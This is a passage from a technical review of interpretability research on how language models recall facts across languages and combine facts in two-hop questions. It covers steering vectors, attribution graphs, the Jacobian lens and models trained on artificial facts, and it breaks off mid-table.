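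To see which language the internal states favour, they used the logit lens to score the full text of the options in the prompt's language and in English, then took the logarithm of the ratio of the two scores. A value above zero means that the state favours the prompt's language. In the smaller Gemma models, the value dipped below zero in the middle layers and rose again near the top. In Gemma 2 27B, it was above zero from layer 22 onwards. Projecting the states onto a few dimensions showed a similar pattern. Parallel questions in different languages mostly clustered together from layer 18 to 38 in the 9B model, but only partly, and only from layer 14 to 26, in the 27B model.

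Languages with a higher ratio tended to have lower accuracy and lower consistency. On mMMLU, the correlation between the ratio and consistency was −0.9 in Gemma 2 2B, −0.5 in the 9B model and −0.4 in the 27B model, though only the first is statistically significant. Lim and colleagues suggest that large models lose less by leaving the shared form because they have room to store knowledge separately for each language. The correlation didn't weaken in the same way on mHellaSwag, where it was still −0.9 in the largest models of both families.

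These correlations are across languages, and rare languages differ from common ones in many ways. A model trained on little Yoruba may answer badly in Yoruba and also fail to map it onto the shared form, without the failed mapping causing the bad answers. Tokenisation could produce the same correlation. The lens score averages over the tokens of each option. Tokenisers tend to split words in rare languages into many pieces, and the later pieces are easy to predict from the earlier ones. That would raise the score of the native text in the languages where accuracy is low.

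The steering test avoids both problems because it changes the states directly. From 50 parallel questions, Lim and colleagues computed the average difference between the last-token states in English and in language m, and added a multiple of it on new questions:

v = average of [h(q_English) − h(q_m)], then h ← h + γv

In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy rose with γ up to a peak between 2 and 3, and the answers agreed more with the English ones. A negative γ, which pushes the states away from English, lowered accuracy. A large push in almost any direction might do that, so the gains are stronger evidence than the drop. On Belebele, the largest gains were in languages written in Latin script where the model had performed poorly. Gains were smaller on mMMLU and in larger models, and in Qwen 2.5 32B, steering on two of the three tests could raise consistency but lower accuracy.

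The gains could come from correcting a bias towards certain answer letters rather than from transferring facts between languages. The model answers with a letter, and the vector is taken just before that letter. If the model is biased towards "A" in Swahili but not in English, adding the English average would correct the bias and raise the score. Shuffling the order of the options would test this explanation.

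### English or a shared form

The two diagnoses seem similar but lead to different recommendations. Lu and colleagues want the model to use its English route, while Lim and colleagues want it to use a form common to all languages, to which English is the closest. Neither set of repairs shows which diagnosis is right. The recall vector in *Paths Not Taken* is an average over languages and also helps English, so it doesn't push the model towards English. Lim and colleagues' vector does point towards English, but if English lies near the shared form, the vector also points towards that form.

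A second vector that leaves English out could separate them. For a Korean question, it would point from the average Korean state to the average over French, Hindi, Swahili and other languages, scaled to the same length as the English vector. If it worked as well as the English vector, the effect would come from the shared form. This outcome is plausible, at least for simple words, because averages made without English still carried the concept in the averaging experiment by Dumas and colleagues.

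The test could be sharper if it used facts that a model gets right in Korean but wrong in English, perhaps about Korean local politics. If steering makes the model process the question as it would in English, the model should start getting these facts wrong. If steering instead moves the question towards a form shared across languages, the model should still get them right in Korean, or even become able to answer in French. Averages over ordinary test questions can't distinguish these two effects, because the model is better in English on most of them.

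### The right answer in the wrong language

Models sometimes answer correctly but in the wrong language. In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3-32B general-knowledge questions from MMLU. When the whole prompt was in Spanish, the model got 76.3% right, nearly the same as in English, but only 0.3% of its responses were in Spanish. Across five languages, when the instructions were in English and the question was not, 8.4% of responses were in the language of the question. BLOOM 7.1B, an older model, responded in the question's language more often but answered few questions correctly. The models write out their reasoning in these tests, so the scores don't measure recall in a single pass.

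To find the layers responsible, Tamo and colleagues decoded words at every layer with the logit lens and ran a language identifier on them. They also measured how similar the hidden states were for the same prompt in English and another language. In Qwen-3-32B, which has 64 layers, English dominated until layer 55, when the target language began to overtake it and the similarity began to fall. Layer 55 is at a relative depth of 0.86, close to the 0.88 at which Qian and Scherrer's patches switched a smaller Qwen model to a specific language.

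The dominance of English before layer 55 is harder to interpret. It appears to contradict Lim and colleagues, who found that a Qwen model of the same size favoured the prompt's language in its intermediate layers. But Tamo and colleagues decoded the model's own responses, which for some languages were nearly all in English, so the lens may partly have been picking up the English word the model was about to write.

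To repair the failures, the team fine-tuned only the last layers on 2,500 business questions in five languages, with the reasoning written in the language of the question. They trained the last two layers of Qwen (1.5 billion of its 32 billion parameters) and the last layer of BLOOM (0.5 billion of 7.1 billion). They then tested the models on other subjects, school mathematics (MGSM) and questions about a given passage (XQuAD).

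| Qwen-3-32B | Before | All layers tuned | Last two layers tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, English instructions: right language | 8.4% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| MMLU, English instructions: correct | 60.5% | 78.8% | 74.4% |
| MGSM: correct | 66.6% | 90.5% | 86.8% |
| XQuAD, average score | 55.5 | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| XQuAD, Hindi | 29.5 | 18.2 | 17.1 |
| XQuAD, Hindi with English instructions | 46.2 | 18.6 | 30.9 |

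Tuning about 5% of the model fixed the output language almost as well as tuning all of it. Tamo and colleagues say this doesn't sacrifice accuracy, which is true of Qwen's averages, but the Hindi reading score fell by more than a third. BLOOM's MMLU average barely moved, from 22.3% to 21.1%, while its Japanese score fell from 28.9% to 18.3% and its Arabic score rose from 10.3% to 17.3%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so these scores are little evidence that BLOOM gained or lost knowledge. The training prompts had English instructions, but none of the questions or reasoning was in English. In a separate check, the rate at which BLOOM answered English prompts in English fell from 99% to 87.5%.

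The middle layers still give nearly the same states for different languages after tuning, which the team presents as evidence that tuning left the model's knowledge intact. But those layers were frozen and lie below the tuned ones, so tuning could hardly have changed their states. Any damage would be in the tuned layers or in how they use what they receive. Qwen gained 20 points in mathematics, probably because it learned from the business questions to lay out its reasoning and answer in the expected form, rather than learning mathematics from them. Such a gain could hide a loss of facts. Asking for single facts in a fixed short format, before and after tuning, would better test whether knowledge was lost.

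It is also unclear whether the late layers *cause* the model to output the wrong language. Tuning randomly chosen layers instead drove accuracy to nearly zero, which Tamo and colleagues take as support for their choice. But tuning every layer did not cause this collapse, so changing the other layers can't be enough to explain it. Because the last layers are next to the output, tuning them could override a choice of language made in earlier layers.

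### The same two-hop question in five languages

In multi-hop questions, a model can also fail when it combines the facts. Sun, Huang and colleagues ask in *Bridging the Language Gap* whether a model that answers such a question in English but fails in another language lacks the facts or can't access them. *Bridge Routing Heads* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed numbers. It extends Biran and colleagues' set of 82,020 two-hop questions from English to Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, and tests Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B.

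For each of the five languages, they kept only questions where the model answered both hops separately in that language, and they applied the same filter against shortcuts as Biran and colleagues. They kept the subject's name in English throughout, so the model did not have to recognise it in another script. The first two rows of the table are derived from their counts, and the last two give the result of a repair described below.

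| | English | Korean | Chinese | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, two-hop questions correct | 35% | 35% | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen, two-hop questions correct | 41% | 27% | 30% | 33% | 25% |
| Llama, failures repaired | – | 41.0% | 51.5% | 51.7% | 36.9% |
| Qwen, failures repaired | – | 23.0% | 31.7% | 12.0% | 34.8% |

When Llama can recall both facts in a language, it combines them about as often in Korean as in English. The sets of questions differ between languages, so small differences in this rate mean little. Most failures aren't cross-lingual. Of the 4,639 questions that Llama failed in Korean, it answered only 519 correctly in English, and the share was even smaller for Qwen. The main obstacle is the multi-hop problem that Biran and colleagues studied only in English.

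Kim and colleagues looked for attention heads that carry the bridge entity to the answer. They estimated each head's importance I on the first-hop question (FH), the two-hop question (TH) and the second-hop question with the bridge supplied (SH), put the three on a common scale z, and combined them:

score = z(I_FH) + z(I_TH) − z(I_SH)

A head scores highly if it matters when the model has to work out the bridge but not when the prompt supplies it. In Llama, 70 of 5,120 heads scored highly in all five languages, and removing them also lowered the answer's probability. Qwen had 42 such heads. Replacing the outputs of Llama's 70 heads with their averages cut the probability of the right answer to between an eighth and a fifth of its normal value in the four non-English languages, while doing the same to random heads from the same layers changed it by at most 5%.

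To repair the failures, the team doubled the output of these general heads on questions that a model answered correctly in English but failed in another language. The table shows the resulting repair rates. Doubling the output of random heads gave average repair rates of 10% in Llama and 5% in Qwen. The model already had both facts in the failing language, so the repaired failures were in how it used them.

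Kim and colleagues conclude that the heads contributed too little in the failed runs. Their own measurements are evidence against this, because the heads' outputs were the same size, to within about 1%, in successful and failed runs. Doubling the outputs may compensate for a fault elsewhere. The general heads also may not carry the bridge. Their ranking depends almost entirely on their importance for the two-hop question, and the team used Patchscopes to check for the bridge only in other, language-specific heads. The general heads might help to extract answers of any kind. Removing them on second-hop questions, where the prompt supplies the bridge, would show whether the damage is limited to multi-hop questions.

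Those language-specific heads overlap very little between languages, which Kim and colleagues interpret as a sign of separate circuits. But they selected these heads after removing the ones common to all five languages. Doubling the language-specific heads repaired 5 to 17% of all failures in the language concerned, so they do contribute something.

### Hops in different languages

A harder test puts each fact in a different language. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave models two documents, one for each hop, in English, French, Russian, Arabic or Chinese. They dropped every question that the models could answer without both documents. For English questions, Gemma 3 27B scored 56.1 out of 100 for word overlap with the right answer when both documents were in English. Changing the language of the first document lowered the score to 55.5, while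 changing the second lowered it to 48.6. Across all models and question languages, the score fell by an average of 0.8 points for the first document and 8.5 for the second.

So scores barely fall when the bridge has to cross between languages, but they fall more when the answer does. This may be because only the answer has to appear in the output, in the right language and wording. The pattern isn't a general rule, since Gemma's score on Chinese questions rose from 32.3 to 36.1 when the second document was in another language.

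The models often reached the answer without being able to state the bridge. When the documents were in mixed languages, Gemma got the first sub-question wrong in 33% of the cases where it answered the whole question correctly in Chinese, compared with 12% for English questions. The first document still mattered in these cases, and adding other documents on similar topics lowered the scores sharply. The model therefore seems to use the bridge in a form it can't reliably put into words.

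In all of these tests, the model reads the facts from the prompt. A test of recall would need one fact that the model knows only in Polish, for example, and a second that it knows only in Indonesian. If the bridge entity reaches a form shared across languages early enough, the model should be able to join the two facts. If the model can retrieve each fact only in that fact's own language, it should fail to join them even when it can recall both.

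## Tracing paths with attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens

Each intervention described so far tests one suspected step, such as the bridge entity at the last token, so the experimenter has to know beforehand what to look for. Two methods developed at Anthropic show many intermediate steps of an answer at once. An *attribution graph* maps which internal features influenced which others on one prompt. The *Jacobian lens* lists the words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Researchers have used both methods on Anthropic's publicly available Claude models and on small research models.

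### Replacing the MLPs with readable features

Attribution graphs need units that are easier to interpret than single neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore train a substitute for the model's MLPs. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding its own input, it reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

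fˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

m̂ˡ = Σ W_decᵏ→ˡ fᵏ, over all layers k up to l

Here xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, fˡ contains that layer's feature activations, and m̂ˡ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets weak activations to zero. Training reduces the prediction error while penalising feature activity. Since one feature can write to many layers, a concept that persists through ten layers can appear in the graph as one feature instead of ten near-copies.

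The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and the largest for an 18-layer research model has 10 million. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with the transcoder, its top next token matched the original's in 50% of test cases. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so very easy tokens didn't inflate the figure.

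The substitute disagrees with the original model half the time, so the team corrects it separately for each prompt. They copy the attention weights and normalisation factors from the original run, and add an *error node* at each layer and position to make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the original's. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model. The correction guarantees this match, so the match isn't evidence that the two reach the answer in the same way.

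### Building and checking a graph

With attention fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the strength

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is how active the source is, and w(s→t) adds up every direct route from its output to the target's input, through the residual stream and the fixed attention. All the edges into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a graph can show that something unexplained affected the answer but not where it came from.

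A short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. Hundreds of nodes may remain. Researchers label these using text examples that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

For the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two parallel paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and the other runs from Jordan's name to features for basketball. Suppressing either starting group strongly affected the answer but had less effect on the other group. This fits the account by Chughtai and colleagues, in which separate contributions add up to the answer.

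To run such checks, researchers suppress a group of features in the original model, often by reversing the sign of their activations, and compare the effects with the graph's edges. However, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that direct effects in the early layers match the graph automatically, because their procedure holds those layers at values calculated from the intervention. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

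The graph and the check both keep the original attention weights, so they can show that information about a bridge moved to the last token but not why the last token attended to the position it came from. This is a serious gap for multi-hop questions, where a model may fail because it attends to the wrong position.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals, and these combine with the Texas features to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that skips Texas, a direct edge from the Dallas features to the features that promote "Austin".

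The team then suppressed groups of features in the original model:

- Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the Texas and Austin features but left the capital-promoting features largely unchanged. The model named other state capitals.
- Suppressing "capital" weakened the capital-promoting and Austin features but left Texas largely unchanged.
- Suppressing the capital-promoting features made the model continue with something other than a capital.

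To test the Texas step, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the matching features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". When they replaced Texas with a place that isn't a US state, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly, which suggests that such places fit less naturally into the pathway for state capitals.

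The swap shows that the later layers can take a state as input and return its capital. It doesn't show how much the original answer depended on the Texas step, because the experimenters made the intervention strong enough to change the output, and an intervention that strong could also override a moderately strong shortcut. Still, finding both routes on one prompt supports Liu and colleagues' idea that an answer can be the sum of contributions from several routes. A test that classifies every answer as either a shortcut or two-hop reasoning would miss this.

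The Dallas example is a selected case. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The example therefore shows that a two-hop route can exist in a deployed model, but not how common such routes are.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

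Lindsey and colleagues also compared the graphs for the same prompt in English, French and Chinese. The prompt asks for the opposite of "small" and ends just after an opening quotation mark. The answers are "big", "grand" and 大.

The three graphs share most of their middle section. Features for smallness and for the idea of an antonym respond in every language and activate shared features for largeness. Other features detect the language of the text around the quotation mark and combine with the largeness features to promote the right word.

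This gives the computation three parts, and the team changed each one separately in all three languages.

| Part changed | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Antonym replaced with synonym | A word similar in meaning to "small", in the language of the prompt |
| Operand | "Small" replaced with "hot" | The word for "cold", in the language of the prompt |
| Language | Features for one language replaced with those for another | The word for "big", in the new language |

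The synonym features came from an English prompt but also worked in French and Chinese. Dumas and colleagues found the same separation of content from output language by swapping whole hidden states, and here the relation is a third separate part. English still has an advantage, because the shared largeness features connect more strongly to the English words than to the French or Chinese ones. This pattern is close to the concept space that Wendler and colleagues proposed.

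The graph is weakest at the central step because the antonym features seem to work partly by changing what the model attends to, and the graph leaves such effects out.

### Training on different language mixtures

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, asked whether shared features depend on English dominating the training text. They trained 12-layer models with 178 million parameters on four mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The share of English ranged from 90% to 20%, with the rest divided equally among the other four languages. They trained another model on equal parts of those four languages, without English. Every model trained on English used a tokeniser built from equal amounts of all five languages, so tokenisation didn't vary with the mixture.

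They then trained cross-layer transcoders on these models and measured how evenly each feature f responds to the languages:

H(f) = −Σ p_l log p_l

Here p_l is language l's share of the text samples that activate the feature. After rescaling, a feature that responds only to French scores 0, and one that responds equally to all five languages scores 1.

In every mixture, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. The model trained without English had the same pattern, with a peak at layers 5 and 6. Its shared features can't be English features, which is the clearest evidence so far that a shared form doesn't require English. The shared form in Llama 2 may still not be neutral, and Harrasse and colleagues accept that models trained mostly on English may favour English.

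The score doesn't measure whether a shared feature carries meaning, since a feature that responds to commas would also score close to 1. The attribution graphs help because they show clusters of multilingual features on the path to particular answers, such as the word for "seasons" after a list of the four. Function words mostly took language-specific paths, as Schut and colleagues found with the logit lens.

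Harrasse and colleagues call the shared middle an architectural property, but their 4-layer models didn't have it and scored about the same at every layer. The researchers attribute this to size, but those models also trained on different text, a collection of simple stories, so depth may not be the only reason.

The output language of the 12-layer models depended partly on a small set of very active features in the final layers. These features received information about the language from early features and directly from the prompt's tokens. Harrasse and colleagues changed them to suppress one language and substitute another. Qian and Scherrer failed to switch Gemma to English by adjusting features, but they worked in the middle layers and used dictionaries made with a different method. Harrasse and colleagues also trained their transcoders on equal amounts of each language, which may have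 produced better language features.

Their results only partly support the "small" case. In prompts such as 'The opposite of "men" is', they too found early features that signal the output language after a quotation mark. But these features didn't appear consistently in other kinds of prompt, so the route that Lindsey and colleagues traced may be specific to quoted words.

The graphs also suggest why the models do worse in Arabic. Even the balanced tokeniser splits Arabic words into small pieces, and layers up to layer 3 work on reassembling them. In a 12-layer model, this takes up much of the depth before the model can retrieve anything. Harrasse and colleagues also link failures outside English to weak clusters in the middle layers and weakly active features in the late ones. Fine-tuning strengthened both the clusters and the features.

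### The Jacobian lens

Transcoders are expensive to train. The Jacobian lens needs only the model itself and some ordinary text. It starts from a small change to the hidden state at layer l and position t. To a first approximation, the resulting change in the final layer at position t′ is the original change multiplied by a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages these matrices over source positions, over the same and all later output positions, and over 1,000 texts:

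Jˡ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hˡ(t), for t′ ≥ t

The readout then replaces all the remaining layers with this one matrix:

lens(hˡ) = softmax(W_U norm(Jˡ hˡ))

On a single prompt, the derivatives mix a state's general tendency to produce a word with the state's particular use in that prompt. Averaging across prompts keeps the general tendency. Including later positions lets the lens detect a concept that the model isn't about to output, such as a bridge entity. If Jˡ leaves the state unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens.

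On a question with the bridge "Mars" and the answer "red", the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only meaningless fragments in the lower ones. The tuned lens shows "red" in almost every layer, which hides the bridge.

On six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the Jacobian lens recovered the most concepts. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two-hop questions and much larger on multilingual prompts. The comparison therefore gives little reason to doubt the earlier two-hop results from the logit lens, but that lens's readings of latent language seem less reliable.

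### Replacing the spider with an ant

The lens also provides a way to intervene. Each word has a direction v in the hidden state, the one that most directly promotes it according to Jˡ. To replace word s with word t, the experimenter puts the two directions side by side in a matrix V, measures how much of each the state contains, and exchanges the two amounts:

c = V⁺h

h ← h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the two amounts, and σ swaps them. Everything in the state outside these two directions stays the same.

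Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" at all positions changed the answer to "6". The experiment was repeated on 50 two-hop prompts, with each replacement chosen at random from the same category as the original. The correct answer for the replacement became the top prediction in 70% of cases in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% of cases in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

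The direction for "spider" might contain part of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer without a second lookup. To test this, the team also swapped the answers directly and varied the layers where they applied each swap. Swapping the bridge took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. If the bridge swap had worked only through the part of its direction that encoded the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

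In another test, the team first built a vector for each bridge without using the lens. They averaged the hidden states from prompts that hint at the bridge in different ways and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all bridges. They split this vector into a part that 25 lens directions can express, which accounted for only 10 to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. They then swapped each part separately on 90 prompts.

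| What the team swapped | Answers that followed the new bridge |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The part of the averaged vector that the lens can express | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held at its normal value | 6% |

Most of the information about the bridge lies outside the lens directions, but the small part inside them has most of the effect on the answer. The last row suggests that the rest acts mostly by restoring that small part in later layers. These results are stronger evidence for a two-hop route than decoding alone, and they cover many more questions than the Dallas case.

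The prompts favour the method, because the model almost always answers them correctly and each of the 50 bridges in the main test is a single token. The swaps apply at every position, so they don't show where in the prompt the model finds or uses the bridge. Where a swap failed, the model may have used a shortcut, or the lens direction may represent the bridge badly.

The team also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was already likely to output next. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero, while most next-word predictions on ordinary text stayed the same. The removal also hurt performance on tasks that don't require joining facts. Sonnet 4.5 fell well below Haiku 4.5 on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test in which the model has to produce the answer itself, though its scores on multiple-choice knowledge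 questions barely changed. Scores on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

### Several steps in a row

Opus 4.5 correctly completes "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the last position, the lens shows the intermediate results in the order the calculation needs them. 21 ranks first at around 71% of the model's depth, 42 at around 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. Adding a difference of average hidden states to change each value worked best at the same depths, so the lens readings match the layers where the values matter.

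In Sonnet 4.5, swaps also showed that later steps use these values. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model output 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it output 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If 63 had merely pushed the model towards a fixed output, both swaps would have given the same result.

However, the lens missed part of the calculation. Replacing 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition in a form that the lens can't read. An attribution graph built from lens directions had the same gap, since most of the influence on the answer passed through unlabelled remainder nodes. The multiplication was partly visible as a feature for "doubled", and replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer to 70.

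Arithmetic is a clear example of serial steps, but the prompt contains all the numbers and operations, so the model doesn't have to recall an obscure fact at each step, as it does in a four-hop question.

### One concept in several questions

A bridge is useful only if different second relations can be applied to it. The team tested this with prompts that ask for different facts about the same thing, such as the capital, language and continent of France. When they made the same swap from France to China for each prompt, the model gave China's capital, language and continent.

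They extended this to countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 192 swaps in total. The new answer ranked first in 76 cases, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps worked for countries and none of 48 for number words. Swaps worked best when the original word was strong in the lens, so the number-word swaps may have failed because the model represents small numbers in another form.

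Countries were also the easiest bridge entities in SOCRATES, perhaps because models represent a country in one form that many lookups can use. Balesni and colleagues suspected that invented facts lack such a form. Using the Jacobian lens to swap invented names would test this, as long as each name is a single token.

### Language in the lens

When Sonnet 4.5 reads a Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of 小 ("small"), the lens shows "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, alongside 大, and also the word "Chinese". Replacing the English "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" changed the output to 长 ("long").

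This is close to the intervention the decoding studies lacked, because it changes the English part of the state and measures the effect on the Chinese answer. But the English and Chinese directions for one meaning may overlap. If the English direction for "big" partly represents bigness in any language, the swap changes that too. A better test would change the English direction while holding the Chinese one at its normal value, and would use more than one example.

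A larger experiment used eight passages and several tasks. In one case the passage was in Spanish, and the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the states at the question's tokens.

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
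| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |

The answers to direct questions followed the swap on nearly every trial, but the language of the continuation didn't. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* concludes that the model can write in a language without using the part of its state that represents the language's name. That is plausible, but the swap changed only the model's states at the question. A model continuing Spanish text can still read the language directly from the unchanged states of the passage. Swapping the language in the passage as well would be a more demanding test.

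The lens can also label the inputs and outputs of transcoder features. One feature responds to the word for "water" in several languages together with common French words such as "avec" and "école". It promotes "eau" and fragments that begin with "ea". The studies of content and output language gave indirect evidence for a final conversion into the output language, and this feature is a small part of that conversion.

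### Where the lens can and can't read

The Jacobian lens gives interpretable readings only between about layer 38 and layer 92, on the same scale of 0 to 100. In earlier layers the readings are mostly noise, and in later layers they show the next token. Within the interpretable range, the same concepts tend to stay in the readings over many positions.

These boundaries could be artifacts of the lens, so the team also looked for a change at layer 38 without using it. They took 40 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a weighted mixture of the input vectors for two countries. In the early layers, the hidden state changed smoothly with the mixture. From around layer 38, it was usually close to one country or the other and switched sharply as the weights changed, so something in the model does change at that depth.

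The earlier layers may still contain concepts. In tests by Hochman and colleagues, LLaMA 3.1 8B completed the necessary processing of a subject by about 14% of its depth on average. The average of the derivatives may be a poor approximation when so many layers remain.

The Jacobian lens also can't fully show a bridge longer than one token. For "photosynthesis", it shows only "phot". The team therefore built a *template lens*, which averages the hidden states just before a chosen word in many short passages and compares them with those before other words. Its success didn't fall as bridges grew from one token to four. In a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, replacing "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" changed the answer from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the answer prematurely in early layers, so it is less reliable for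 finding the order of steps.

Outside researchers can't repeat the Claude experiments directly, because Anthropic doesn't publish the models' weights. The team has released its code and prompts, and the website Neuronpedia hosts a version of the lens for open models. The Claude experiments don't show whether small models have the same middle band, which matters because most of the evidence on multi-hop recall comes from small open models.

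Llama 3 8B would be a good place to start, since Patchscopes found the answers to its four-hop questions at an earlier layer than the first bridge. The lens probably can't read those answers at layer 4, but a swap in the middle layers could still test whether the model relies on them. If it does, replacing the first bridge from layer 12 upwards should not change the output. If the output follows the new bridge, the model was still working through the chain well after layer 4.

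## Models trained from scratch on artificial facts

Researchers can't be sure that a correct answer from Llama 3 didn't come from a shortcut in its training text. They can remove this doubt by inventing a small set of entities and relations, writing all the training text themselves, and training a transformer on it from random weights. They then know which facts the training text contains and which of those facts never appear in it as part of a two-hop question.

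These setups are less realistic than ordinary language-model training. In most of these artificial worlds, each name is a single token and each sentence follows one template. The facts are random, so a model can't infer who a person's teacher is from other facts about them. The models are small, and their training includes many two-hop questions for each fact and often repeats the same sentences thousands of times.

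### Late generalisation

Much of this work follows *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), which trained models on single facts and on two-hop questions made from some of those facts. According to *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026), the models learned to answer questions that combined facts in new ways only after training far beyond the point of memorising the training questions, a delay called *grokking*. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) adopts one explanation, that two solutions compete inside the network. One stores what the training questions contained, and the other recalls two facts in turn.

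The second solution is a two-stage circuit in which shallow layers retrieve the bridge entity and deeper layers use it to retrieve the answer. Even after grokking, however, Wang and colleagues' models failed when the facts in a question had never appeared in any training combination. The deeper layers need their own copy of the second fact, and training doesn't push the model to store one there if the fact only appears alone. The same ordering problem underlies "hopping too late", but here the researchers know exactly which facts the deeper layers could have learned.

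### Which of the two facts matters

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, separated the two hops. Their world has 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 facts, 20 for each entity. They chose a random 5% of the facts to be *isolated*, meaning that the model saw them only on their own. The other 95% were *practised*, meaning that they could also appear in the 273,600 two-hop training questions. Each question is three tokens, an entity and two relations, and the model has to produce the final entity.

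An 8-layer model trained on this data for 3.5 million steps recalled every type of single fact. It also answered new questions perfectly when both facts were practised. When only the first fact was isolated, accuracy rose later and ended above 80%. When the second fact was isolated, accuracy stayed near zero, whether or not the first fact was practised.

So the first hop generalises to facts the model has never combined, and the second doesn't. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens and found the bridge at the first relation's position by layer 5. After that layer, the answer began to emerge at the second relation's position. Early in training, however, the answer was already visible when the bridge wasn't, because the model had memorised the whole question. Such memorisation is one way an answer can appear before its bridge, as in the layer-order inversion that Liu and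 colleagues reported.

The researchers then swapped states between facts. If the question asks for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", for example, they would replace the layer-5 state that represents Lennon with a state taken from another fact that also leads to Lennon, such as who wrote one of his books. If the model still answers "Yoko Ono", both facts produce Lennon in a form that the second hop can use. When they replaced the state with noise, the model no longer answered correctly, so it depends on that state.

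Early in training, the swap usually failed. It began to work for states from practised facts just as accuracy rose on questions with two practised facts, and later for states from isolated facts, as accuracy rose on questions whose first fact was isolated. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the alignment of these states drives generalisation. But because of the causal mask, the state at the first relation is the same whether or not a second relation follows. Inserting the state from another fact is therefore very close to asking the two-hop question that starts from that fact, so the swap's success rate and accuracy on those questions would almost inevitably rise together. The test shows that the bridge passes through one state in a reusable form, but it isn't independent evidence of what causes the improvement.

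### Upper layers that output instead of looking up

The second hop fails because training on single facts only trains the upper layers to turn an answer into an output. The lower layers have already found that answer by layer 5. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to use a bridge entity and a relation to retrieve something new.

Two tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the upper layers do substantial work on two-hop questions and less on single facts. In the first, a fixed linear map predicted the final state from the layer-5 state almost perfectly for single facts, but did clearly worse for two-hop questions. In the second, they blocked attention over three layers at a time. Blocking attention from the relation to the entity in layers 6 to 8 barely affected performance on single facts, while blocking attention from the second relation to the bridge entity in those layers reduced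 two-hop accuracy to nearly zero.

The upper layers were able to look up the isolated facts all along, but had not been trained on those facts in the form that a bridge takes. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which the team collected layer-5 states for the entities and relations, paired them to represent the isolated facts, and trained only layers 6 to 8 to produce the right answers. Accuracy on questions with an isolated second fact rose substantially, even though this training included no two-hop questions about the isolated facts.

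### Repair by sharing weights

Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler fix, giving the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four. This turns the network into a *looped transformer* with two passes, so a fact that the bottom layers learn is also available in the top layers. The table gives the results for GPT-style models, and its last column uses real facts from Wikidata, written in natural language.

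| First fact, second fact | Ordinary, artificial facts | Looped, artificial facts | Looped, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|
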